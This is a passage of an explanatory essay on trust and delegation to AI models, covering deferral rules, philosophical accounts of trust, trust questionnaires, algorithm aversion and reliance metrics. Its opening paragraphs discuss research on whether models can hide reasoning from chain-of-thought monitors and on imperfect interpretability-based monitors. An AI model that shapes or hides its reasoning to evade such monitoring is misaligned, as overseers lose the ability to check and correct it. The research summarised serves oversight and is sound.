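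These models are now old, and newer results are mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models have little control over what they write in their reasoning. This is reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning can't easily use it to hide something. In November, however, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some kinds of training can increase this control, and that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but expect that monitoring models by reading their reasoning will get harder as the models become more capable.

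Jack Lindsey of Anthropic has the same worry. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

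Even the people who build the largest models can't yet explain a model's reasoning as fully as the strictest form of intrinsic trust would require. Partial explanations may still be useful. According to Lindsey, tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are improving, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, although they are not reliable enough to be the main defence. Users can check these translations by planting a known fault in a model and seeing whether the tool reports it, and whether the tool reports no fault when there is none. Reading a translation isn't enough to check it, and the same is true of a chain of thought.

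## Trust as willingness to hand over control

People use models they don't fully understand, and they have to decide how much control to give them. A hospital that buys a mammogram network has to choose which exams radiologists will still read, and a lender has to choose which applications a loan officer will still review. Lipton distinguished four senses of trust, and one of them, comfort in relinquishing control to a model, is about this choice.

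Lipton says that handing control to a model isn't expected to make results worse if the model tends to make mistakes where people make them too and is usually right where people are right. But if the model gets cases wrong that people get right, there may always be some advantage in keeping a person in charge.

### Two models with the same number of errors

A clinic has 900 ordinary cases and 100 of a rare kind to decide. Its doctor is wrong on 10% of the ordinary cases but only 5% of the rare ones, perhaps because she takes more care over them. Model A is wrong on 4% of the ordinary cases and 40% of the rare ones. Model B is wrong on 8% of the ordinary cases and 4% of the rare ones.

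| Who decides | Errors on ordinary cases | Errors on rare cases | Total errors | Total cost if a rare error counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 90 | 5 | 95 | 140 |
| Model A | 36 | 40 | 76 | 436 |
| Model B | 72 | 4 | 76 | 112 |
| Model A, with the doctor on rare cases | 36 | 5 | 41 | 86 |

The two models are equally accurate overall, and both are more accurate than the doctor, but only Model B is safe to use without supervision. It does better than she does on both common and rare cases, so a clinic that let it decide every case would make 19 fewer errors. Model A makes eight times as many errors as the doctor on the rare cases, which are too few to have much effect on its overall accuracy.

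Model A is still the better choice for a clinic that keeps its doctor and can tell the two kinds of case apart. If the doctor takes the rare cases, the total falls to 41 errors and she has a tenth of her old workload. Sharing cases with Model B does not reduce errors, because the doctor does no better than Model B on either kind.

The last column shows the results if a mistake on a rare case, such as a fast-growing cancer, does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. Using Model A alone is then about three times as bad as using the doctor alone. Model A alone is worse than the doctor alone whenever a mistake on a rare case does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

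Lipton's "no expected cost" refers to an average, so individual patients can still be worse off, because Model B and the doctor may be wrong about different people. If their mistakes are unrelated, switching to Model B helps about 88 patients whose cases the doctor would have got wrong and harms about 69 whose cases she would have got right. Switching would harm no one only if the doctor also got wrong every case that the model gets wrong. To check that, the clinic would need both sets of decisions on the same cases. Counting errors also leaves out things people value in a human decision, such as a defendant's chance to explain a missed hearing to a judge.

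### Rules for passing a case on

The clinic could share out its cases because the example labels them as ordinary or rare. Real cases usually come without such labels, so a model needs a rule for when to answer and when to pass a case to a person. C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on character recognition, published the standard rule in 1970. Say that a wrong answer costs 1, and that passing a case on costs c, which covers both the person's time and the person's own mistakes. If the model's likeliest answer has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average. The model should therefore abstain when

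1 − p > c

If c is 0.1, the model answers only when it is at least 90% sure.

The same comparison works when some errors are worse than others. Suppose that missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a needless recall, and having a radiologist read the exam is a fifth as bad. For an exam with probability q of cancer, the expected loss is 100q for the answer "no cancer", 1 − q for the answer "cancer", and 0.2 for a reading. The network should clear the exam if q is below 0.2%, recall the woman if q is above 80%, and leave everything in between to the radiologist.

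In the Norwegian screening data, cancer was present in about 0.1% of exams that scored 1 to 7, 0.3% of those that scored 8 or 9, and 6.2% of those that scored 10. The radiologist would therefore read every exam that scored 8 or more. If a missed cancer were only 50 times as bad as a needless recall, the limit would rise to 0.4%, and the network would also clear exams that scored 8 or 9. The weights given to these two errors are invented, and the Swedish hospitals don't let the network clear any exam by itself.

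Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities, but calibration alone isn't enough. Suppose Model A reports 96% confidence on every ordinary case and 60% on every rare one. With c at 0.1, it decides the ordinary cases and abstains on the rare ones, which leads to the 41 errors in the table. Now suppose it reports 92.4% confidence on every case. It is still perfectly calibrated, since it is right in 92.4% of cases, but it never abstains, and the clinic has 76 errors again. The rule helps only if the model is less confident on the cases it is more likely to get wrong. A network that has learned a shortcut, such as recognising the hospital an X-ray came from, may be very confident even when the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

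The rule also applies the same penalty to every handover, as if people were equally good at every case. Suppose a network is 70% sure about each image in a blurry batch, and radiologists get half of such images right. With c at 0.1, Chow's rule hands them all to the radiologists, who make 50 errors per 100 images where the network would have made 30.

Learning to defer, a family of machine learning methods, drops this assumption. For each case x, it estimates the probability m(x) that the model will be right and the probability h(x) that the person will be. If the person's time costs t, the model's answer costs 1 − m(x) on average and the person's costs 1 − h(x) + t. The model should pass the case on when

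h(x) − t > m(x)

If the person's time doesn't matter, each case goes to the person or the model, whichever is more likely to be right. Chow's rule is the special case in which the person is equally accurate on every case. Under the newer rule, the clinic's doctor gets the rare cases from Model A, because the doctor has a 0.95 chance of being right on them and the model has a 0.60 chance, and gets none from Model B. Counting rare errors ten times doesn't change who should take which case, because it makes a mistake equally worse whether the doctor or the model makes it.

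Estimating h(x) requires past cases with records of both the person's decision and the true outcome. Screening programmes can often supply these, but courts mostly can't. The method also assumes that people will decide as well after the handover as before. A doctor who sees 100 rare cases instead of 1,000 mixed ones might improve with practice, or she might lose her sense of what an ordinary case looks like. Her error rate on the rare cases would have to rise from 5% to 40% to match Model A's, but if the gap between person and model were smaller, a smaller decline would erase her advantage.

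### Recognising hard cases in advance

Neither rule works if nothing distinguishes a hard case from an easy one until after the decision. The clinic can work out how good its sorting has to be. Let s be the share of rare cases that go to the doctor, as they should, and f the share of ordinary cases that go to her by mistake. Model A and the doctor then make

76 + 54f − 35s

errors between them. Perfect sorting gives 41. If the clinic instead sends her a random tenth of all cases, the total is about 78, slightly worse than leaving everything to the model. A person in the loop therefore reduces errors here only if she gets the right cases.

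If a rare error counts ten times as much as an ordinary one, the weighted error total is 436 + 54f − 350s. The total for Model B alone is 112. To get a lower total with Model A, the clinic has to recognise at least 93 of the 100 rare cases, even if it never sends the doctor an ordinary one by mistake. That is a demanding standard because rare cases provide few examples to learn from. A clinic that isn't sure it can sort cases this well should probably choose Model B.

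Sometimes a simple fact is enough to identify the hard cases. Any nurse can apply Epic's rule to ignore early sepsis scores when there is no blood count yet. Similarly, a hospital that knew about the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data could have sent every asthma patient to a doctor, but it couldn't have done so for patterns that nobody had found.

### Trust as relying without checking

These rules say when handing over control is a good policy. Some philosophers have gone further and defined trust itself by the control that someone gives up. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, use "control" to mean gathering and processing more information about whether a trustee can be relied on for a task. They distinguish three forms of trust:

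- **Simple trust:** X is willing to rely on Y to do something that serves X's goal, and plans to do so without deliberately seeking or processing further information about Y's ability to achieve it.
- **Reflective trust:** X believes that Y is trustworthy, meaning that Y has properties that are objective reasons to rely on it without control.
- **Paradigmatic trust:** X has both simple and reflective trust in Y.

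A tourist who follows a stranger's hand gestures to a hotel has simple trust, and may have no opinion of the stranger. Two colleagues whose countries were once at war have only reflective trust if each concludes from experience that the other is trustworthy but is too suspicious to stop checking.

Simple trust doesn't depend on the trustee's motives, so a person can place it in a network, and Hatherley's argument doesn't apply. Simple trust also differs from Nguyen's unquestioning attitude. A climber who never inspects the rope but worries about it all the way up has simple trust without the unquestioning attitude.

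Durán and Pozzi ask whether simple trust is more than reliance. People rely on many things, such as light switches, without updating their beliefs about them, so it is unclear why reliance should need monitoring when trust doesn't. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, avoids the problem by treating trust as a quantity that all reliance has to some degree. Other things being equal, people trust a model more the less they monitor it. They also trust it more if they are more confident that it will succeed and expect to gain more from its success.

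Ferrario gives the example of Bob, a lung specialist who uses a model to detect COVID-19 on X-rays. Like his colleagues, Bob follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. But he also compares the model's documentation with the latest research, interrupts other doctors for second opinions, and asks an engineer to build him a special interface. He relies on the model as appropriately as his colleagues do but less efficiently, so in Ferrario's view he trusts it less.

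Ferrario and Loi argue in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that, on this view of trust, an explanation would increase a doctor's trust only if it gave her good reason to check the model less. They doubt that it does, because using an explanation to judge an output is itself a way of checking. In their example, a dermatologist and a network disagree about a skin lesion. The dermatologist overrules the network after an explanation shows that it was responding mainly to pixels far from the lesion. The explanation makes his use of the network more reliable without changing the network itself, and his patient can trust the two of them together partly because he doesn't fully trust the network.

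### Trust as granting discretion

Philip Nickel describes the same handover as a grant of authority. On this discretionary account, as Durán and Pozzi present it, a doctor trusts a model when she gives it authority over a limited question because she predicts that it will perform well and thinks that it should, given its purpose. For example, she might let a model estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery, a question she used to answer herself. The model has no moral obligations, but its designers are obliged to make sure that it does what she expects.

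Durán and Pozzi object that Nickel's account leaves it unclear what the doctor trusts. If the model's makers bear all the responsibility, perhaps she trusts them rather than the model, and Nickel leaves this possibility open.

A bigger limitation of this account is that the person who grants the discretion often isn't the one at risk. A judge can let a risk score determine whether someone is released, but the defendant hasn't granted the score any authority. The account explains what the model's makers owe the judge better than it explains what anyone owes the defendant.

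### A radiologist who audits and a nurse under orders

A radiologist might believe that a network is excellent and let it clear most exams without her, but still re-read 20 of the cleared exams every month. Strictly, she doesn't meet the definition of simple trust, because she plans to keep gathering information about the network, yet it seems natural to say that she trusts it. Ferrario and colleagues call belief in a trustee combined with continued checking a "deviant" form of trust, and they suggest unconscious causes such as ethnic hatred, sexism and racism. None of these explains why the radiologist checks, since she has a good reason to.

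Ferrario and Loi allow for a careful physician who considers a model trustworthy only if someone supervises it to catch obvious errors. This is closer to the radiologist's attitude, but it conflicts with the earlier definition of trustworthiness, which requires reasons to rely on the model *without* supervision.

Ferrario and colleagues say that past checks are compatible with trust as long as the person doesn't check in the current instance. The radiologist could then trust the network on the exams she leaves alone but not on the 20 she re-reads. Her case fits the discretionary account more easily. An employer can give someone the authority to make decisions and still review a sample of them later, but not if the employer approves every decision in advance.

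Her audits also help keep her trust warranted, because they can show her when the network gets worse. But small audits are slow to find rare faults. If a fault affects 1 in 100 exams, a random sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including at least one affected exam. Over a year of monthly audits of that size, the chance rises to 91%.

Suppose a nurse thinks the sepsis alarm is useless, but hospital policy requires her to act on every alert and she has no time to check any of them. She relies on the alarm without monitoring it. Ferrario and colleagues accept that people may have simple trust because they lack the time to check, so she seems to have it, unless acting under orders means she isn't "willing" in their sense.

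Ferrario and Loi discuss a related case in a footnote. A physician rightly believes that a model is trustworthy, but he isn't free to supervise it and wishes he were. They say he lacks full, warranted trust because his belief isn't the reason he doesn't check the model. By the same test, the nurse would also lack warranted trust, but the test doesn't settle whether she has simple trust.

On Ferrario's account, anyone who relies on something trusts it to some degree, so the nurse must have some trust in the alarm. The lack of checks raises her trust, and her low confidence in the alarm reduces it. Ferrario also uses confidence to explain the reverse case, in which Bob's hospital makes him carry out a series of checks. His trust in the model can still grow because he becomes more confident in it. But if confidence explains both cases, it seems to matter more to trust than monitoring does, and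 a researcher who only counted checks would misjudge how much Bob and the nurse trust their systems.

On the discretionary account, the nurse doesn't trust the alarm, which is the more natural answer. Granting authority counts as trust only if the person expects the model to do well, and she expects it to do badly. The decision to grant authority was also the hospital's, not hers. She has given up more control than the radiologist but trusts the model less.

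### Deciding how to decide

The nurse decides whether to treat a particular patient for sepsis, while the hospital decides how such choices will be made. Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit (1999) called these two kinds of decision first-order and second-order. Second-order strategies include adopting a rule or a presumption, following a routine, proceeding in small steps, and delegating. People often choose a strategy before a case comes up so that they have less to think about when one does. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, apply the distinction to AI. Acting on a model's recommendation is a form of delegation.

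Someone deciding whether to hand over control has more options than choosing between a person and a model. A lender that doubts a network's predictions for self-employed applicants could use a fixed rule for them instead, or give each of them a small loan and raise the limit as they repay. A clinic could start by letting a model handle only a few cases whose outcomes the clinic will learn quickly.

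Benk and Sokol's main complaint is that researchers treat nearly every use of AI as a question of how much to trust its output. They think this approach suits small-world problems, in which people can list the options and possible outcomes in advance. In large-world problems, people can't do this and may not be sure what they are trying to achieve. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. A decision tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one, but asking only which path is shorter is too narrow, because the left path has no trees to shelter under. The hiker takes it, slips on the wet ground and injures their head.

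Chow's rule, learning to defer and the clinic example all assume a small world, where people already agree on what counts as an error and how much worse one error is than another. This is a fair approximation for mammograms, although people can disagree about how bad each error is. It is a poor one for a judge who must weigh a defendant's job and children against the risk of a missed hearing. A formula can divide those cases between judge and model only after someone has put numbers on things that people don't agree how to compare.

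Deciding what should replace the formulas is harder. Benk and Sokol would judge a decision by how well people framed the problem and whether they chose a suitable strategy. They admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful, however sound the reasoning behind it.

### From advice to sole decision

An organisation that delegates to a model can keep more or less of the decision for people. The examples in this table run from the least control given up to the most:

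| Degree of handover | Example | What people still do | Errors that people may not catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Epic's sepsis model | Decide on treatment for every patient | Patients whom neither the model nor the staff suspect of having sepsis |
| Second reader | Transpara in Linköping, for exams with low scores | One radiologist reads each exam | Cancers that both the radiologist and the network miss |
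| Triage | The TOTAL scorecard for US mortgages | Assess the applications that the model doesn't accept | Risky loans among those it accepts |
| Sole decision | LumineticsCore, a test for diabetic eye disease | Examine the patients whom it refers | Diseased eyes that it reports as healthy |

Transpara also triages exams in Linköping, since its score determines which ones get a second human reader. One product can therefore have different degrees of control within the same hospital.

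The US Federal Housing Administration insures mortgages, and its TOTAL scorecard (a statistical model, not a deep network) rates applications as "Accept" or "Refer". An underwriter has to assess every "Refer" by hand, so the model can speed up an approval but can't refuse anyone by itself. This protects applicants from wrongly low scores better than it protects the insurer from wrongly high ones. A medical screening programme would usually want the opposite arrangement, in which a model could call for further tests by itself but couldn't decide alone that a patient needs none.

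LumineticsCore analyses photographs of the retina and reports whether a person with diabetes should see an eye specialist. No doctor has to interpret the images. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018 under its earlier name, IDx-DR. A specialist can correct its false alarms, but a patient whose disease it misses may not find out until the next test, usually a year later.

How much control people should hand over to a model depends on which cases it gets wrong. Model B could safely make every decision in the invented clinic. Model A would be dangerous as the sole decision-maker, but suitable for triage if the clinic could recognise the rare cases. It would help as an adviser only if the doctor knew when to ignore it.

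An official label such as "advice" can also overstate how much control people have. Benk and Sokol point out that when a tool offers a single answer that the user can only accept or reject, the AI effectively makes the choice. The nurse who has to act on every alert has even less control, though her hospital may call the alarm decision support. Experiments are needed to measure how often people overrule a model.

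Control can also be hard to take back. If the network in Linköping got worse, the hospital could return to two readers for every exam, provided it still had enough radiologists in practice. A clinic that installed an automatic eye test because it had no specialist would have nobody to take over.

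## Measuring trust by what people say and what they do

The nurse who has to act on every sepsis alert relies completely on an alarm that she thinks is useless. A researcher who counted how often she follows it would conclude that she trusts it, but one who asked her would conclude that she doesn't. Psychologists have measured trust both ways, and the results often disagree. Most of their questionnaires are based on two definitions that predate today's deep learning models.

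### Trust as willingness and trust as attitude

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) is about trust between people who work together. It defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to what another person does, because one expects that person to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Someone who trusts in this sense is willing to take a risk but may not end up taking it.

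The definition separates trust from cooperation, predictability and confidence, which people confuse with it. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because he knows their manager would punish the colleague for cheating him. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make employees willing to bring him bad news. A confident person doesn't consider the risk at all, so Nguyen's experienced climber, who no longer thinks about the rope, is confident in it but does not trust it under this definition.

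Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to cases where the trustor perceives the trustee as acting with a will of its own. A network that reads mammograms hardly meets this condition, but researchers who apply the definition to AI often quote it without the condition, as Miller does.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. They argued that trust guides people's reliance on a system, especially when it is too complex to understand completely. They also distinguished misuse, relying on automation when one shouldn't, from disuse, not using it for tasks it does well.

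A person can hold an attitude without being willing to act on it. A radiologist may be convinced that a network would help her find cancers but refuse to let it clear exams by itself, since she would have to answer for any cancer it missed. She trusts the network by Lee and See's definition, but only partly or not at all by the older one.

### Turning the definitions into questionnaires

Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, turned the 1995 definition into four statements and asked workers at a small plastics manufacturer to rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. Two of the statements express trust. A worker who agrees with them would let top management have "complete control over my future in this company" and would be comfortable giving it a critical task without being able to monitor it. The other two express a wish to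 keep management away from issues that matter to the worker and to have "a good way to keep an eye on top management", and agreeing with either lowers the score.

Workers also rated statements about management's ability, benevolence and integrity, which the 1995 model treats as reasons for trust rather than as trust itself. The company then introduced a better system for appraising workers' performance. Among workers who had experienced the new system, trust rose significantly, but the ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity, considered separately, did not. This is some evidence that willingness to be vulnerable is distinct from a good opinion of the trustee, although all the ratings rose.

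These statements count any wish to monitor as a lack of trust. The radiologist who re-reads 20 cleared exams every month would probably say that she wants to keep an eye on the network, and that answer would lower her trust score, even though her audits help keep her trust warranted.

Most questionnaires about trust in machines are based on a 12-item list by Jian and colleagues, which covers qualities from deceit to reliability and integrity. According to Miller, a later scale for explainable AI by Hoffman and colleagues also builds on it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used only four statements, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind".

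They quote Lee and See's definition but define trust in their own questionnaire as a belief in the AI's integrity, benevolence, trustworthiness and predictability. In the 1995 model, integrity and benevolence are reasons for trust, and predictability alone isn't enough for it. Two papers can therefore both report "trust" when one has measured willingness to give up control and the other has measured a favourable opinion.

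Participants answered the four statements very consistently. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how closely answers to a set of questions are related, was 0.89 out of a possible 1. But people can answer consistently without all thinking of trust. The AI in this experiment sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake, so it is hard to say what a participant meant by agreeing that it kept their best interests in mind.

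### Why ratings and behaviour come apart

Miller distinguishes perceived trust, which people report, from demonstrated trust, which they show by relying on a machine. One way to observe demonstrated trust is the trust fall game, named after the exercise in which someone falls backwards and hopes that others will catch them. Participants watch a machine work, then choose whether to rely on its answers to further problems or solve those problems themselves.

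How much people say they trust a system and how much they act on that trust are related, but not closely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system also followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so their ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice. Some of the remaining variation is surely noise, since both measures are imperfect. Reported reliance tended to be higher among people who used the system's explanations and lower among those who used the underlying evidence.

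Ratings can also stay the same while behaviour changes, so a questionnaire alone can miss the change. When Schemmer and colleagues added explanations to the AI's advice on hotel reviews, participants who had started with the wrong answer switched to the AI's right one 38.9% of the time, compared with 29.6% without them. Average trust was 4.40 out of 7 with explanations and 4.45 without.

Several ordinary causes can separate the two measures:

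- People may have no choice, like the nurse, or may follow advice they distrust because every alternative looks worse.
- They may think well of a model but better of themselves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US military academy at West Point with the general public. The two groups rejected correct advice from an algorithm at nearly the same rate, 44.4% and 45.1%. The paper counts this as aversion to algorithms but concedes that some people may simply have been sure of their first answer.
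- A rating usually sums up a model as a whole, whereas reliance happens case by case. Someone can trust a network in general and still see that it has mistaken a scratch on the image for a lesion.
- A person may agree with a model without relying on it, because they had already reached the same answer.

Ratings are still worth collecting, since a doctor who dislikes a tool may stop using it as soon as her hospital lets her. There is also evidence that they can predict whether people delegate tasks to each other. Mayer and Davis report a 1996 study in which veterinarians' trust in a staff member helped to explain whether they delegated risky tasks such as giving anaesthesia. But a high rating doesn't show that people follow a model at the right times.

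### Abandoning an algorithm after it errs

The best-known experiments on delegation to algorithms are by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In 2015 they asked people to make forecasts, for example of how well business school students would do, and to choose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts, some of them wrong, were less likely to choose it than participants who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than the person. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

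This is a mistake for someone who only wants the bonus. The participants forgave a person for errors that were larger, on average, than the ones that made them lose confidence in the model. The model made ordinary errors that any forecaster makes, though giving up on a model can be reasonable after a single absurd error.

In 2018, the same researchers found a partial remedy. People were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and they forecast better as a result.

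Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, applied the idea to a different task. They asked 280 people recruited online to predict how many bikes customers would rent in a given hour, from facts such as the temperature and the time of day. Participants made 20 predictions and could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. They learned beforehand that a model was available and that its predictions were off by 80 bikes on average.

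| What participants could do with the model | People | Chose to use it | Average error, in bikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept its predictions unchanged or do without it | 92 | 51.1% | 128.3 |
| Move each prediction by up to 50 bikes or do without it | 88 | 73.9% | 109.5 |
| See each prediction and change it freely | 100 | No choice to make | 100.0 |

Letting people make small changes clearly increased use of the model, as in 2018, but the changes themselves probably didn't improve the predictions. If the model was off by its usual 80 bikes on these tasks, people in the first group who didn't use it must have been off by about 179 to produce the group's average. If those who refused it in the second group did equally badly, the people who used and adjusted it were off by about 85, so their changes made the predictions slightly worse. That loss was small compared with the benefit of getting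 more people to use the model. With no limit on changes, the average error was about 20 bikes higher than the model's own.

Half the participants also saw graphs of how each feature affected the model's predictions. Among participants who had a choice, 63.9% of those who saw the graphs chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The graphs may have a small effect on accuracy that the experiment could not detect. Bohlen and colleagues estimated that detecting an effect as small as their data suggested would take 1,289 participants.

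This experiment supports the 2018 finding. It doesn't test the 2015 one, because its participants knew the model's average error but never saw it make a mistake before they chose.

### Preferring an algorithm's advice

Other experiments found the opposite of algorithm aversion. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) asked people for a numerical estimate, showed them advice, and let them revise their answer. They told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants generally moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, which Logg and colleagues called algorithm appreciation.

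Researchers often measure such movement by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a person in a photo weighs 70 kg, is advised 80 kg, and settles on 76 kg, the weight of advice is (76 − 70)/(80 − 70) = 0.6. A value of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it entirely. This measures how much the advice influences the final guess, whether or not the advice is good.

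The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst's participants avoided a model after seeing its errors, while Logg's had generally seen none. Hospital staff might therefore be eager to use a new network at first, then too quick to drop it after seeing a few mistakes.

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes both attitudes as dependent on context. In its survey of earlier work, aversion tends to be stronger among older people, women and experts in the subject, and weaker among people with more education. Logg and colleagues found the same pattern among experts. The experts' aversion could be a bias, but an expert who knows more than the algorithm has less to gain from following it. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring whether the expert or the algorithm was right.

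### Delegating without knowing one's own ability

A person who can pass cases to a model has to estimate, for each case, who is more likely to be right, just as a deferral rule does. Andreas Fügener and colleagues tested how well people do this when classifying images. People gained little from an AI when they chose which images to pass to it, but when the AI kept the images it could classify with high confidence and passed the rest to people, the two together did better than either alone. The people were mostly trying to delegate sensibly, but they misjudged which images they could classify themselves.

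An invented example shows how much this can reduce accuracy. Suppose half the images are easy and half are hard. A model is right on 75% of each kind, while a person is right on 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. If she gives the model exactly the hard ones, together they are right 85% of the time. If she can't tell which ones are hard for her and gives it a random half, they are right only 71% of the time, which is worse than the model alone.

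A person could know a model's accuracy exactly, have no feelings against it, and still delegate badly because she misjudges her own ability. A questionnaire about trust in the model would miss this mistake.

### Switching and holding firm

To find out whether people rely on advice at the right times, Schemmer and colleagues have them answer each question twice, once before seeing the model's advice and once after. They count only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of the two is right, and they calculate two rates:

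- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the model's answer, out of those where the person started wrong and the model was right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where the person started right and the model was wrong.

Failing to switch in the first group of cases is under-reliance, and switching in the second group is over-reliance. Perfect reliance would mean 100% on both rates.

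Suppose two people each work through a set of cases with a model. In 20 of each person's cases, their first answer is wrong and the model's is right, and in 10 the reverse is true.

| | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice, out of 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Holds firm against wrong advice, out of 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Correct final answers, out of 30 | 18 | 18 |
| RAIR | 70% | 40% |
| RSR | 40% | 100% |

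The two users are equally accurate, but they need different help. User 1 over-relies on the advice, accepting six of the ten incorrect pieces, although she also rejects correct advice six times. All 12 of User 2's errors come from under-reliance, that is, from rejecting correct advice.

The two rates leave out cases where the person and the model agree from the start, and this matters. Suppose there were 70 more cases in which both users agree with the model from the start and keep their answers, 60 where everyone is right and 10 where everyone is wrong. An older measure of reliance, which counts every case, would put User 1's rate of following right advice at 92.5% instead of 70%, and her rate of rejecting wrong advice at 20% instead of 40%. It would count the 60 right answers she already had as following advice, and the 10 errors she had already made as failing to reject it.

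The two rates also have to be read together. Someone who switched at random in 30% of disagreements would get a RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 70%, for a total of 100%. Only a total above 100% shows an ability to tell right advice from wrong. User 1's total is 110% and User 2's is 140%, so User 2 is much better at judging advice, although he takes too little of it.

This check changes the interpretation of the hotel review experiment, in which 199 participants each judged 16 reviews. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers picked the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. These add up to only 101.5%, which means participants switched to wrong advice nearly as often as to right advice. Schemmer and colleagues took the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but a general reluctance to switch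 would produce the same numbers.

With explanations, RAIR rose to 38.9% and RSR fell slightly to 69.5%, for a total of 108.3%. That would be a modest improvement in judgment, but each of the four rates has a standard error of about 3 points, so the improvement may not be real. The difference in final accuracy, 56.3% with explanations and 53.9% without, was not significant either.

Later experiments show a similar pattern. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples increased RAIR compared with explanations that only highlighted features, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. This would be expected if examples mainly made people more willing to switch to the AI's advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one kind of advice and 3.8 with another, but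 there was no evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. In one comparison, people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without.

### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the terms "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" mix up two problems. A person may follow a model too often or too seldom overall, or may follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases.

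They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the model when the two disagree:

γ = P(final answer is the model's | the model's answer differs from the person's)

The appropriate level of reliance is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the model's answer, and always picks the answer with the better expected result. A person over-relies if their γ is above this level and under-relies if it is below. Over-reliance in this sense describes a person's overall habit, whereas Schemmer and colleagues use the term for an error in a single case.

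The framework compares four scores:

- R₀ is the score from always following the model or always following oneself, whichever is better.
- R is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- Rᵐ is the best score possible for someone who follows the model exactly as often as the real person does.
- B is the real person's score.

The most that a perfect combination of person and model could add is Δ = R − R₀, and the loss has two parts:

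reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

Judged in hindsight, with a decision-maker who knows which answers were right, the two users come out like this:

| Correct answers, out of 30 | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal decision-maker (R) | 30 | 30 |
| Best possible at the user's own reliance level (Rᵐ) | 30 | 18 |
| The user (B) | 18 | 18 |
| Lost through the reliance level | 0 | 12 |
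| Lost through poor discrimination | 12 | 0 |

User 1 follows the model in 20 of 30 cases, 14 where it is right and 6 where it is wrong. The ideal decision-maker also follows it in 20, so on this definition she doesn't over-rely on it, even though she follows it in the wrong cases. User 2 follows it in only 8 cases and chooses them all correctly. Telling him how accurate the model is might be enough to help him, but it would do little for User 1, who needs a way to recognise the model's mistakes.

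Always following the model would give 20 correct answers, more than either user got. With R₀ at 20, Δ is 10, and each user's loss is 1.2 times the maximum possible gain from combining person and model.

User 1 also illustrates a contradiction that Guo and colleagues find in earlier research. When people with a model do worse than the model alone, they seem to need to follow it more, but many of their errors come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should follow it less. Both patterns apply to User 1, and simply following the model more or less often would not fix her main problem.

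Hindsight sets an impossible standard, since nobody knows in advance which advice is right. Suppose the only useful clue is whether an image is blurry. The model is right in 16 of the 18 disagreements over clear images and in 4 of the 12 over blurry ones. The best policy is then to follow it on clear images and oneself on blurry ones, which gives 24 correct answers. User 1 follows the model 20 times where this policy would follow it 18 times, so now she does over-rely, but only slightly. Of the 6 answers she loses against the policy, following too often accounts for less than one, and choosing the wrong cases for more than five. (User 2's perfect choices can't come from this clue alone, so he must have had another one or been lucky.)

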